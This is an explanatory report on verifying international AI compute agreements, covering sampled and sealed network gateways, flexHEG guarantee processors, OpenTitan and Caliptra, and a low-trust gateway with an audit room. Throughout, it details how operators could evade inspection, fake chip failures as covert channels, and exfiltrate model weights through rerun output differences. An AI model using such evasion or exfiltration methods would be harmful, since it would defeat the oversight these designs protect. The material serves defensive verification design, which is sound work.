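Under the 2012 procedure, the host guards the working unit from certification until use. The inspectors also guard it, starting at the draw, and guard their sample until it reaches their own laboratory. A swap at an airport would defeat the inspection, so the sample needs seals and an escort. On their slides, MacArthur and colleagues call the selection "the tip of the iceberg" and say the difficulty is keeping track of all the copies.

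The gateway should receive its secret keys only at installation. Otherwise, the auditor might find useful keys in the units it takes home.

Once gateway 417 is running, inspectors need to return only occasionally. Harack and colleagues have them return when the operator wants to change or replace equipment, when the auditor demands an inspection, or when a random check is due. The operator's representatives can accompany the inspectors throughout, as hosts do in nuclear inspections.

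Testing a device without warning is easier in a data centre than in a weapons store. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to imagine how inspectors could put a radioactive test source into a measuring system without the host knowing which source it was. In a data centre, an auditor could open an ordinary customer account and send a few requests without the operator knowing which customer was the auditor. The auditor could later demand the records from those minutes and check that they include its requests.

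When a gateway fails, Kouzes and Fuller would have the inspector randomly choose one spare as the replacement and another for examination, so an operator can't fake a breakdown to bring in a unit of its choice. But each repair uses two spares. If 5% of 1,000 gateways fail each year, five years of repairs use 500 spares, in addition to the 1,000 units in service and the 50 dismantled at the start. The spares must stay under joint seal for those five years, and a single undetected break-in at the store could compromise every later repair. MacArthur and colleagues warned that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities "are not well understood".

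### Access to a gateway that has handled secrets

The operator has good reason not to release gateway 417 after six months in service. A gateway that works as specified holds only a few milliseconds of traffic at a time, but a rigged one could have been saving customers' conversations in storage that the operator doesn't know about. Wiping the known memory would not remove them.

The easiest remedy is to examine the sealed spares from the same batch. They have never handled customers' data, so the auditor can take them away and destroy them. Examining them can reveal a fault that was in the whole batch from the start, but not what somebody did to gateway 417 after installation. For that, the auditor has to rely on seals, cameras and checks in the operator's building.

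Another remedy is to remove the memory and release the rest. MacArthur and colleagues wanted equipment to be "unclassified at rest", with no sensitive data in any component once the power is off. A gateway's designer could come close by keeping traffic only in memory that needs power to hold data, and putting that memory on a removable card. Technicians could then take out the card and shred it while both sides watch. The operator should not remove the card alone, because it could take out a hidden component at the same time. The auditor can't dismantle the card, but can count its chips and X-ray it before it is shredded. A cautious operator might still object that the FPGA also has memory.

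The nuclear specialists disagreed on how strict to be. Kouzes and Fuller allowed inspectors to examine a replaced module in private "when appropriate", whereas Tolk's rules forbid this after any sensitive measurement. The operator of a commercial data centre may be able to accept more risk than a weapons laboratory, especially if the traffic was months old and came from ordinary customers.

If the operator will release nothing, the two sides could examine the gateway together in the operator's building and then shred it. This would be better than shredding it unexamined, which protects the operator's data but destroys the auditor's evidence. The auditor's instruments might also have to stay behind, because they could have picked up data. This examination would be less thorough than one in the auditor's laboratory, but the parties could choose which retired units to examine by another random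 draw, so the operator would have to assume that any unit might be examined.

### Deterring an operator that wants to stay undetected

An operator that cheats on an agreement usually still wants the benefits of the agreement, so it has to keep the cheating secret. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. In a simple model, it will not cheat if

p × C > G

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of exposure and *G* is the gain from cheating. If the auditor's only chance is a 5% sample, exposure has to cost more than 20 times the gain. At 40%, it has to cost more than 2.5 times the gain.

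By this reasoning, even a sample with a low chance of detecting a violation can deter an operator that has a lot to lose, such as a state whose rivals would abandon the agreement if they caught it cheating. Deterring a company that risks only a fine may require a much higher chance of detection.

A cheating operator has to get past the seals, cameras and guards as well as the sampling, and keep its own employees from reporting it, for as long as the altered gateway is in place. If the auditor dismantles 50 of the 1,000 gateways each quarter and replaces them, a single altered unit has a 64% chance of being found within five years. This would use 200 gateways a year, and the operator would have to let the auditor dismantle used units.

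Kouzes and colleagues recommended first asking similar questions about how the host could fool the equipment, how likely it is to use each method, and what it would lose if caught. They considered the answers sensitive, and thought a host would be more wary if it did not know every method the inspectors used. With a joint draw, the operator knows how many units the auditor has taken but need not know what the laboratory does with them.

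The model is least reliable when the stakes are highest. A government that believes a lead in AI would be decisive may accept almost any penalty, and one that plans to leave the agreement soon has little to lose from exposure. A plausible excuse also weakens deterrence. If the operator can blame half of all detections on malfunctions, *p* is effectively halved.

### Faults, false alarms and a sequence that ends in a finding

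An operator could fake chip failures to send a message and hide them among the genuine ones, because the point at which an answer breaks off can encode up to 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues used figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model to estimate that an AI chip fails unexpectedly once per 50,000 hours of operation, so a data centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day. At that rate, an operator could send roughly 1,000 bits a day, which is too little to steal a model but enough to leak a few encryption keys.

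Cankaya and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious failure rates. If failures were independent, a day with 130 or more would occur by chance about once in five years. But the daily number would normally vary by about ten either way, so five fake failures a day would not stand out. Real failures also cluster, for instance after a power dip, which makes it harder to set a threshold for what counts as suspicious.

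A broken gateway would give the operator a greater opportunity to cheat if traffic could continue without it, so the link should close whenever its gateway stops working. The operator then gains nothing from breaking the gateway, but an auditor or vendor that could crash gateways remotely could shut down the data centre. Keeping some of the jointly sealed spares nearby would shorten the interruption.

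Laboratory findings can be ambiguous too. Suppose 2% of honest units differ from the drawings in some small way, perhaps because the factory ran out of one capacitor and used another. A sample of 50 will contain at least one such unit 64% of the time. If the auditor initially thought there was a 5% chance that the operator had altered ten of the 1,000 gateways, an unexplained difference in the sample should raise that estimate only to about 6%. At this point it would usually be a mistake either to accuse the operator or to ignore the difference.

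Baker and colleagues list possible responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a shutdown of the suspect computers. The parties could turn these into a fixed sequence with deadlines. Suppose the laboratory finds that one gateway's memory chip has twice the documented capacity:

1. The laboratory stops work, photographs the chip and calls in the operator's experts before it removes anything else. Both sides seal the remains.
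2. Within a week, the operator and the vendor give an explanation, such as that the smaller chip had gone out of production. A standing commission of experts from both sides considers it. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control have found such commissions helpful.
3. Within a month, the auditor opens more spares, especially those with memory from the same delivery. If they all have the larger chip and the purchase records agree, a substitution at the factory is the likely explanation. The parties still have to decide whether they can tolerate the extra memory. If only one unit has the larger chip, the explanation fails.
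4. The auditor inspects gateways in service and may ask to see more than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it can demand that the operator switch off the affected computers in the meantime.
5. By a fixed date, the commission records a fault, a violation or an unresolved case.

Unresolved cases need consequences, because otherwise an operator could build up a large violation from many small ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties that apply only with some probability. The parties could also agree on how many unresolved cases to tolerate per year. Extra inspections are themselves a mild penalty. In some ambiguous cases, the IAEA has a nuclear facility's whole inventory checked again, which is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records.

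The sequence must also cover a refusal to cooperate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, cites the IAEA's call for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium production. North Korea refused the inspection. Unless the gateway rules count a refusal as a violation, an operator with something to hide could stop at step 3 and leave the case unresolved.

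### An auditing body with few engineers

A new auditing body might have dozens of inspectors but only a handful of engineers. It could still do much of the work itself, because its staff don't need to know chip design to count units, take part in the draw, run the shuffling program, escort the samples, compare photographs of seals, hash firmware on their own laptops and keep the record of faults.

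Auditors would need outside laboratories to judge images of a chip or look for a backdoor in its source code. Hiring several laboratories helps if they can fail independently. Three laboratories that all compare the chip with a reference image from the vendor are still relying on the vendor. The same problem arises if they use the same analysis software, depend on the same government for funding, or receive samples that somebody else selected.

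The body can test the laboratories' competence with blind tests, sending them units with planted changes mixed in with clean ones. A laboratory that misses 30% of such changes has only a 3% chance of finding ten out of ten. These tests don't show whether a laboratory is honest, because a dishonest one could report every planted change and stay silent about the one its government made.

Using laboratories from rival countries offers some protection against dishonesty. If any one of them can trigger further inspection, a cover-up works only if every one of them misses the alteration or stays silent. A hostile laboratory could also make false accusations, but these are easier to check than a clean report. A laboratory that claims a cell on a chip is wrong has to say where it is, and other laboratories can look at the same place. The laboratory should therefore stop as soon as it finds something,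 so that further polishing doesn't destroy the evidence.

States may not want to depend on a common body. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, using shared declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Each could draw on its own weapons laboratories and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be more willing to trust a neutral third party, because it would have less reason to steal secrets or sabotage equipment. But they think a third party would take longer to set up and might be less effective, partly because it would have no major intelligence service.

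Publishing the gateway's design would give a small body access to more expertise than it could hire. Harack and colleagues suggest large rewards for anyone who finds an important flaw, since outsiders may notice something that even the great powers' engineers miss. But outsiders can study only the design and the units they can buy, not the gateways in the operator's building.

An auditing body that can't judge the evidence may carry out every procedure correctly and still provide little security. Johnston and Warner (2020), in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, call measures that look protective but do little to stop a malicious adversary "security theater". As vulnerability assessors, they often found it in domestic and international nuclear safeguards. An auditing body would risk this if its inspectors photographed every seal but nobody on its staff could tell which of two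 conflicting laboratory reports was right. The body needs at least a few engineers who can tell, and their jobs should not depend on the operator, the vendor or the laboratories they are judging.

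## Processors that both sides could vet

Some proposed rules depend on how many chips trained a model and how much computation they used. A gateway on a data centre's outside links does not record either number. The best evidence for both is next to the AI chips, which are too complex for inspectors to check. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose that rivals inspect a much smaller chip instead. They would place an open-source "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip, or each small group of chips, and seal both inside a secure enclosure. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It is flexible because the parties can update the processor's firmware when the rules change.

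### What the processor observes and signs

In the ideal version, the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can read all the data and instructions going in or out. It can also read some of what is inside the chip. It checks the operator's claim on the spot and signs a short certificate stating, for example, that training a certain model took fewer than an agreed number of operations. The auditor receives the certificate but never sees the model, its training data or the exact number of operations.

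Large training runs use thousands of chips, so the guarantee processors must be able to identify which chips are working together. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how encryption could make this possible. The operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then creates a key for its own outgoing data and sends the key only to the processors on the declared list. An undeclared chip that receives the data cannot decrypt them.

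The guarantee processor also has to check the calculations. The operator's software would report each operation, and the processor would repeat a random sample. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to keep up with one of that chip's 192 main computing units. If it repeated one operation in 192, an operator that falsified 1,000 operations would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection. An operator that falsified only one would nearly always escape detection, but hiding a large training run would require falsifying far more.

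Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the agreement only requires evidence of past use. For a promise about future use, the enclosure would have to disable the AI chip when somebody opened it, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses, because an operator that has decided to break the promise openly won't mind leaving traces.

The processor could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might block the AI chip unless it received a firmware update every three months or so. An operator has good reason to fear this, since anyone who could withhold the update could shut down the data centre. Petrie and colleagues would reduce the danger by requiring several states to approve each change to the rules. They also describe a version that issues certificates but cannot block the chip, which an operator would probably accept more readily.

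### Keeping the AI chip out of the inspection

Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor on the AI chip's main data path an interlock. If all data enters and leaves the chip through the interlock, the auditor can treat the chip as a black box. A Trojan in the chip could still corrupt a calculation. It could also leak a model slowly through hidden channels such as the timing of messages, but otherwise it could send a model out of the building only if the interlock encrypted the model for an approved recipient. For a claim about traffic, the trusted computing base shrinks to the guarantee processor, its firmware and the enclosure.

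The interlock's position determines how fast it must be. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its own memory, 900 with neighbouring AI chips and 128 with the rest of the server and the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. Encrypting the traffic between neighbouring chips would take 900 × 10⁹ × 75 operations per second, or about 3% of the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Encrypting the memory traffic would take about 11%, and encrypting the traffic with the server and wider network would take about 0.5%.

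They consider the network card a promising place to start. It handles the traffic between servers, it often contains encryption hardware, and a data centre can replace it without redesigning the AI chip. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers.

But a network card cannot monitor what happens inside a server rack. In Nvidia's largest racks, 72 chips can exchange data over links that bypass the card. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, they would perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in the draft AI treaty, in a little over five months. The card would detect training data arriving, but not the computation done with it.

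To check what the AI chip computed, the guarantee processor would have to read the chip's memory, and those readings pass through hardware that nobody has inspected. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator may be able to fake them. They leave open how hard it would be to falsify the whole record using genuine network data and fake memory readings. The black-box argument is therefore convincing for claims about network traffic but weaker for claims about what the chip computed.

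### Four steps for one processor

Baker and colleagues set out four steps for securing each layer of a verification device. Someone discloses the design, inspectors confirm that the device matches it, experts test the design for flaws, and the parties repair or work around any flaws found. The table applies these steps to a guarantee processor on a network card.

| Layer | Disclose | Confirm | Test | Repair |
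|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program and operating system | Publish the source code | Both sides compile it; the startup code checks the result | Test cases, hired attackers, formal proofs | An update that both sides sign |
| Firmware | Publish the source code | Signature checks, plus a physical reading of the first-stage code | The same | An update, or a new chip if the fault is in permanent code |
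| Hardware | Publish the circuit description and layout | Dismantle a random sample; watch the manufacture | Formal proofs and laboratory attacks | Revoke the chips' keys and use other evidence until replacements arrive |

Because each layer relies on the one below it, inspectors should settle the hardware first, although it takes the longest.

As an alternative to publication, Baker and colleagues mention using a designer and factory that the verifier trusts. The US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry Program might serve this purpose for American inspectors. Between rivals, this would only shift the distrust to the operator, who would refuse to install a processor from a factory the auditor trusts.

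A guarantee processor's software can be much smaller than Linux because it needs no graphical interface and very few drivers. Small hypervisors, which are programs that keep other programs separate, have tens of thousands of lines of code instead of millions. A security expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues was confident that such a hypervisor could be suitable for high-stakes use after extensive auditing.

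Hardware repair is harder to plan for. Suppose a laboratory discovers, a year after installation, that a brief change in voltage makes the processor's permanent startup code accept unsigned firmware. The parties can revoke the keys of the affected processors so that their certificates no longer count, but the auditor then loses its evidence about every AI chip behind them. The agreement has to provide for this period, perhaps with more on-site inspections and staff interviews.

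### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Designers of a guarantee processor could build on two open projects. Both produce a root of trust, the component that checks the first code a device runs and protects its keys. A root of trust does only part of a guarantee processor's job, because it can establish which firmware started but doesn't track an AI chip's calculations.

OpenTitan is further along commercially. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the chip, made by Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebooks after seven years of work with outside partners. Google expected to have it in its data centres later in 2026. More than 40,000 tests run on the design every night, covering over 90% of its code and functions. The buyer can take over the authority to approve firmware, so the manufacturer need not co-sign each update. Rivals would have to extend this feature to require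 signatures from two owners.

The published material includes the circuit description, documentation and tests. On its *OpenTitan* page, lowRISC, the non-profit company that looks after the project, lists what a chipmaker must obtain elsewhere, including the factory's memory and power circuits, some of the vendor's software, and analogue circuits such as the source of random numbers. These parts are usually proprietary, but the random number source and the memory are among those that inspectors would most want to see.

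lowRISC also notes that the existing chips are not for sale on the open market. An inspector therefore cannot buy samples anonymously and compare them with the installed ones, as the nuclear designers recommended. The inspector can run the open design on an FPGA, but this gives no information about Nuvoton's silicon.

Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded in 2022, is a block of circuitry that other companies can build into their server chips, including processors, AI chips and network cards. In *Caliptra 2.1*, a post for Microsoft, Bryankel (2025) counts 1,640,145 logic gates in the complete block, about 62% of them for encryption and key storage. At roughly four transistors per gate, that is under seven million transistors, thousands of times fewer than in a leading AI chip. If a factory made the block with 28-nanometre technology, one laboratory working at the blue team's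 pace in the experiment with planted changes could probably photograph its cells in a few days.

The Caliptra project publishes the code, documentation, test benches and validation results for every release. Outside firms carry out formal verification, and the security company NCC Group (2023) assessed an early version. Work on the tests continues, and the CHIPS Alliance (2026), which hosts the project, published a programme for an October 2026 industry conference that included a talk on wider testing of Caliptra's encryption circuits, random-number generator and processor core.

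According to the CHIPS Alliance, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD has committed to using it in its server chips. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) forecast that the first chips containing it would reach the market in 2026. Axiado, which makes security chips for servers, advertises a chip that includes Caliptra.

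A design can be open for anyone to read without being jointly controlled. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that anyone may contribute, but the four founding companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. All four are American. A Chinese laboratory could study every line of the design but would have no vote on the next version.

### An open block inside a closed chip

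Caliptra's specification calls for chipmakers to adopt the code without changes but explicitly excludes how they build the block into their silicon. Inspectors could therefore confirm every gate of the block and still be mistaken about the rest of the chip.

Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust might be a decoy that answers inspectors' challenges correctly while an unpublished circuit elsewhere controls which firmware the chip runs. A genuine block can also be connected insecurely to the rest of the chip. An undocumented test line, for example, might let the chip read the block's keys. If the block served as an interlock, a second route from the chip's memory to the network might bypass it, and its reports would then be accurate but cover only part of the traffic.

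To rule out bad connections, an inspector has to trace every wire that crosses the block's boundary. Ruling out a decoy or a second route also requires examining the whole chip to show that nothing else on it does the same job, which defeats the purpose of having a small block.

A separate chip on the board avoids most of this work because its connections are outside the silicon, where inspectors can photograph or X-ray them. But the operator's technicians can reach those connections too, and Petrie and Aarne point out that signals inside a chip are much harder to modify. A separate chip therefore protects better against the vendor than a built-in block does, but worse against the operator. Rivals who suspect each other's chipmakers should probably choose the separate chip, because they can protect a board with seals and an enclosure but have no comparable remedy for a closed chip.

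### Joint design and observed manufacture

Petrie and colleagues expect an international agreement to begin with whatever commercial design is already in use. Experts from each side would review the documents and source code and ask the reason for every design decision. They would investigate any suspicious choice that the designers could not justify, and laboratories would dismantle samples. The parties would then draft a new design together. Joint review offers more than publishing the design, because the designers have to answer questions and the rival's engineers can insist on changes before the chip is made.

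Petrie and colleagues would also separate the production of key components from a factory's other work and put it under extensive oversight. Observers could check that the masks came from the agreed files, count the wafers and seal the finished chips. But they could not see a changed transistor during production, so the parties would still need to dismantle a random sample of chips.

Observers can also limit the vendor's power over keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the production line publish its own list of the chips' public keys, so anyone can compare them. The vendor could not later pass off a laptop as a guarantee processor by certifying an extra key for it, because that key would be missing from the lists. The lists do not help if the vendor has kept copies of the chips' private keys.

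A chip made on an older production line would be easier to inspect, and the parties would have more factories to choose from, but it would be slower. A current network card handles up to 800 gigabits per second, so a processor running at 500 megahertz would have to encrypt 1,600 bits in every clock cycle to keep up. Repeating AI calculations on a chip from an old line would be harder still. Even 1/192 of a chip with tens of billions of transistors has a hundred million or more, at least fifteen times the size of Caliptra.

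The designers could divide the work between two chips. A small chip from an old line would hold the keys, make the decisions and control a faster chip that does the bulk encryption. Standard encryption has only one correct output for a given input, key and starting value, so the small chip could check the faster one by re-encrypting a few packets and comparing the results. Petrie and Aarne accept that a less powerful processor might be good enough for the calculations.

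They also suggest using FPGAs, whose regular structure may make physical irregularities easier to spot, or having three processors from different manufacturers vote on each result. The vote protects the parties only if no government can influence two of the three manufacturers.

### Proofs, laboratory attacks and bounties

A guarantee processor is a good candidate for formal verification because its most important rules are short. One rule might be that it never signs a certificate if the total exceeds the limit, and another that no outside port can read the key memory. Baker and colleagues point to seL4, a general-purpose operating system whose developers published a proof of its code in 2009. In the talk *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple, who originated the idea, cites a 2013–2017 project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, as evidence that people can write software with no exploitable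 bugs.

These examples make proofs of the firmware look realistic. But a proof about a circuit assumes that its gates work as specified, and an attacker can make them malfunction with a laser or an unstable power supply. Someone therefore also has to test the real chip by attacking it.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes how the German research institute exposed the chip's silicon, tried to disturb it with lasers, and looked for keys in side channels, which are physical traces such as a chip's power use. The OpenTitan project publishes its test tools, so other laboratories can repeat the measurements. The work led to several hardening measures, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The evaluation is useful evidence about outside attackers but much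 weaker evidence about a backdoor, because the institute worked with the design teams and was trying to break the chip, not compare its silicon with the published layout.

Public hacking contests bring in more attackers. Petrie and Aarne cite one for Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller and an account of a low-cost laser attack on the chip. Baker and colleagues propose either an international competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, or attacks by intelligence services. They would do this after the first pilot projects and before mass production, when changes are still cheap.

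A bounty works best on flaws that the finder cannot sell for more elsewhere. A state that found a way to forge certificates would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and so might a private researcher who sells to a state.

### Secrets, delays and state attackers

The guarantee processor can be fully open without exposing how an AI chip works, which removes the largest objection about trade secrets. Other companies hold the remaining secrets. Changes to an AI chip's firmware need its maker's signature, and a factory may refuse to publish the designs of its memory circuits. Replacing the network card requires less help from the AI chip's maker, but the biggest cloud companies have their own cards and network protocols. Petrie and Aarne expect these companies could switch, at considerable cost.

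Time is a more serious problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading AI chip designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance. If the manufacturer started in December 2026, that would happen between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction. They thought that added components or firmware updates could be ready in two to four years if they were easy to integrate. That estimate may be too low, since OpenTitan took seven years, although a new project could reuse much of its design.

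Funding has been modest. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general. Petrie and Aarne's development plan would cost $10 million to $100 million. IFP, an American think tank, published a proposal by one of the flexHEG authors for a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The grants would cover less than half of that programme even if all the money went to flexHEG. One early prototype measures power use in fine detail. These measurements are hard to falsify without physical changes and can show when a chip is busy, but the prototype is still far from an interlock that reads the data.

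The enclosure may be the weakest part. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures. An AI chip is also harder to enclose than a small cryptographic device, because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out.

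How much this matters depends on what each break-in costs, which Petrie and Aarne could not estimate. An operator would have difficulty hiding the work if it had to open thousands of enclosures, but it might need to open only one to steal data, because each processor holds the keys to whatever its partners send it. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to have such flaws, and would rely on physical inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage to make them hard to exploit.

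## Designs that need no jointly trusted processor

Rivals could spend years agreeing on a guarantee processor, because both have to inspect and accept the same chip. Sandia's recent information barrier divides the supply of hardware and firmware between the parties, but both still depend on one FPGA. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway so that each side relies only on its own electronics, which it uses to check the other side's. The parts that both must inspect are passive, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light.

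Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, extends the idea to a complete system of monitoring and auditing. The goal is equipment that the parties could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. The overview recommends giving much lower priority to AI chips and general-purpose processors that rival states could both trust. It treats a chip as untrustworthy, even after inspection, unless the party relying on it had it made and assembled in its own country. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the overview a working draft and asks readers to point out mistakes.

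### Splitters, one-way links and enclosures

A manufacturer makes the simplest kind of optical splitter by fusing the glass cores of two fibres so that part of the light crosses from one to the other. The splitter has no power supply, memory or logic, so it can't contain a hidden program, and an inspector can examine the joint under a microscope. Each branch carries only part of the light, so a badly made splitter could leave one party with a copy too faint to read.

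The auditor needs a one-way link to tell the operator's audit equipment which records to check, and the operator wants to be sure that nothing comes back along the same fibre. An optical isolator blocks light travelling backwards, but only at the wavelengths it was designed for. Cankaya therefore also wants the sending end to have a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end a sensor but no laser. The operator can add splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

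The enclosure has to ensure that the monitored links are the only way data can leave. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes combining enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, with materials costing less than 1% of the monitored cluster. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold hidden signals below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them.

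| Part | Purpose | What an inspector must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Splitter | Gives both sides the same signal | It contains only glass, both branches carry enough light, and each branch goes where the drawing shows |
| One-way link | Carries requests in or results out | The receiving end has no laser, and no light travels backwards |
| Cables and connectors | Join the parts in the agreed order | No fibre bypasses a splitter, and no connector contains electronics |
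| Enclosure | Closes other routes out of the building | It has no unlisted cables, its power lines have filters, and its radio and sound sensors work |

These checks are far easier than comparing millions of transistors with a drawing. If a part needs destructive examination, Cankaya wants it to be easy to unplug so that inspectors can send it to a laboratory at short notice.

### One answer on its way out

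Suppose a model has answered a customer's question and the answer is leaving the data centre in small packets. In Cankaya and colleagues' "Secure Gateway Device", each packet goes through these steps:

1. The gateway cleans the packet. It overwrites the header fields that a sender can normally choose, using random values that the operator and the auditor generated together in advance. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right place, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule.
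2. Splitters give each side a copy of the cleaned traffic. Each side checks with its own device that the gateway used the agreed random values.
3. The auditor's hash processor hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets together. It ignores the headers, so the operator does not have to store them.
4. A splitter on the hash processor's output gives the operator a copy of the hash. The operator computes the hash again from its own record of the packets and compares the two.
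5. The hash enters a forwarding stage that the operator controls. This stage reads the hash and transmits it again at a regular time, which removes any message that the auditor's device might have hidden in the signal.
6. Another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded hash to the auditor's hash processor, which checks that the operator has not changed it.
7. The hash reaches the auditor. Both sides record the time of arrival themselves, because a timestamp from the gateway could contain hidden data.
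8. Weeks later, the auditor picks this hash at random. The operator looks up which answers it covers and submits them for checking, along with the questions. The checking facility recreates the packets, hashes them and compares the result with the stored hash.

In step 3, the parties must choose how many packets go into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues give an example with 150 packets per hash and one token (a word or part of a word) per packet. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator has to produce both answers when the auditor challenges that hash. Larger groups need less storage but make each challenge more work to answer.

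Very small groups would also expose customers' data, because the auditor could hash likely inputs until one matched. If each hash covered one token and the rest of the packet was predictable, a table of about 200,000 entries would reveal every word. Cankaya and colleagues assume a chip that computes 200 trillion hashes per second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. With about 1,000 plausible choices for each token, that is enough to guess nearly seven tokens in a row. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each package, or 100 packets in each hash.

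The operator's comparison in step 4 detects a false hash but does not by itself stop it from leaving. The forwarding stage could stop it by holding each hash until the comparison is complete.

The auditor has a different difficulty in step 6, because its hash processor has to use equipment that the operator controls to report any hash that the operator changed. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel as an open question. In the overview, the hash processor signs its hashes, which would help because the auditor could recognise an altered hash on arrival and would notice if hashes stopped coming.

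### Speed, cost and unfinished work

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the gateway in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, less than a two-thousandth of the capacity of one 100-gigabit link. They argue that the gateway is feasible because others have built equipment that does parts of the job. Researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits per second with a reprogrammed network switch, and the German stock exchange uses 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp trading traffic. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve copies of a published hashing circuit could handle about 410 gigabits per second and fill 13% of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. That is more than the roughly 320 gigabits per second that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would produce if it sent out 200 million tokens per second.

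Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports tests of the hashing step on a server with 32 processor cores. Two fast functions kept up with a 400-gigabit link when packets were 1,500 bytes or longer, but no function kept up at 512 bytes or below, and the gateway's packets would average about 200 bytes. The two fast functions use a secret key and are not designed to resist someone who knows it. The operator would need the key to check the auditor's hashes, and could then look for different data that matches an old hash. BLAKE3, a conventional cryptographic hash without this weakness, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. It is faster on larger inputs, so hashing many packets together might solve both the speed and security problems. Amodo Design left the FPGA version for future work.

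*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that the materials for a site with 200,000 AI chips would cost $885,000, which covers 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion cost of a comparable data centre, even with capacity for 100 times the expected customer traffic. Storage would cost more. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would fill 45,000 hard drives in a year, costing about €22.5 million, though better data management could cut this by a factor of 100 or more. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

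These figures assume ordinary commercial chips. The $4,000 FPGA comes from an American company, so a Chinese auditor following the overview's rule about domestic manufacture would need a different one. Most countries can't make a suitable chip.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the largest gap in the design is that an operator could hide information in the small output differences that normally occur when an auditor reruns a model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, developed checks that reduce the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, which Cankaya and colleagues convert to about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The calculation assumes that every chip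 is busy and the operator controls every answer, but even a hundredth of that rate would matter. Cankaya and colleagues conclude that reruns should be made to reproduce the original output exactly.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of undeclared computing from leaving the building, but it doesn't prevent the computing itself. An operator could secretly train a forbidden model and keep it on its own drives until abandoning the agreement.

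### The audit room

The gateway paper proposes sending the challenged data to a separate verification facility and leaves that facility's design to others. The overview proposes an audit room inside the operator's data centre, so that secrets never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

Cankaya recommends at least three small clusters of computers in the room, possibly no more than three racks in total. The operator, the auditor and a third party each rely on a different cluster, and the clusters have different suppliers, hardware and software. Splitters give all three the same data. Each cluster hashes the data and compares the result with the hash the auditor received months earlier. It then reruns the job with the operator's recorded settings, checks that the answer is the same, and applies the rules of the agreement. If the three verdicts match, a short message in an agreed format leaves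 the room. If they differ, nothing leaves and the parties investigate.

The operator fails the challenge outright if it cannot produce data that match the hash. If the data match but rerunning the job gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the job or the settings, or the equipment may have malfunctioned.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, and a party may have none that it trusts. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted device supervise a fast untrusted chip. The trusted device sends the chip the question but withholds the answer in the operator's records. The chip computes an answer, and the trusted device compares the two. A rigged chip can't fake a match without access to the recorded answer. The operator must also have no other way to send the chip that answer, for instance through the settings supplied for the rerun, so those settings should be few and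 short.

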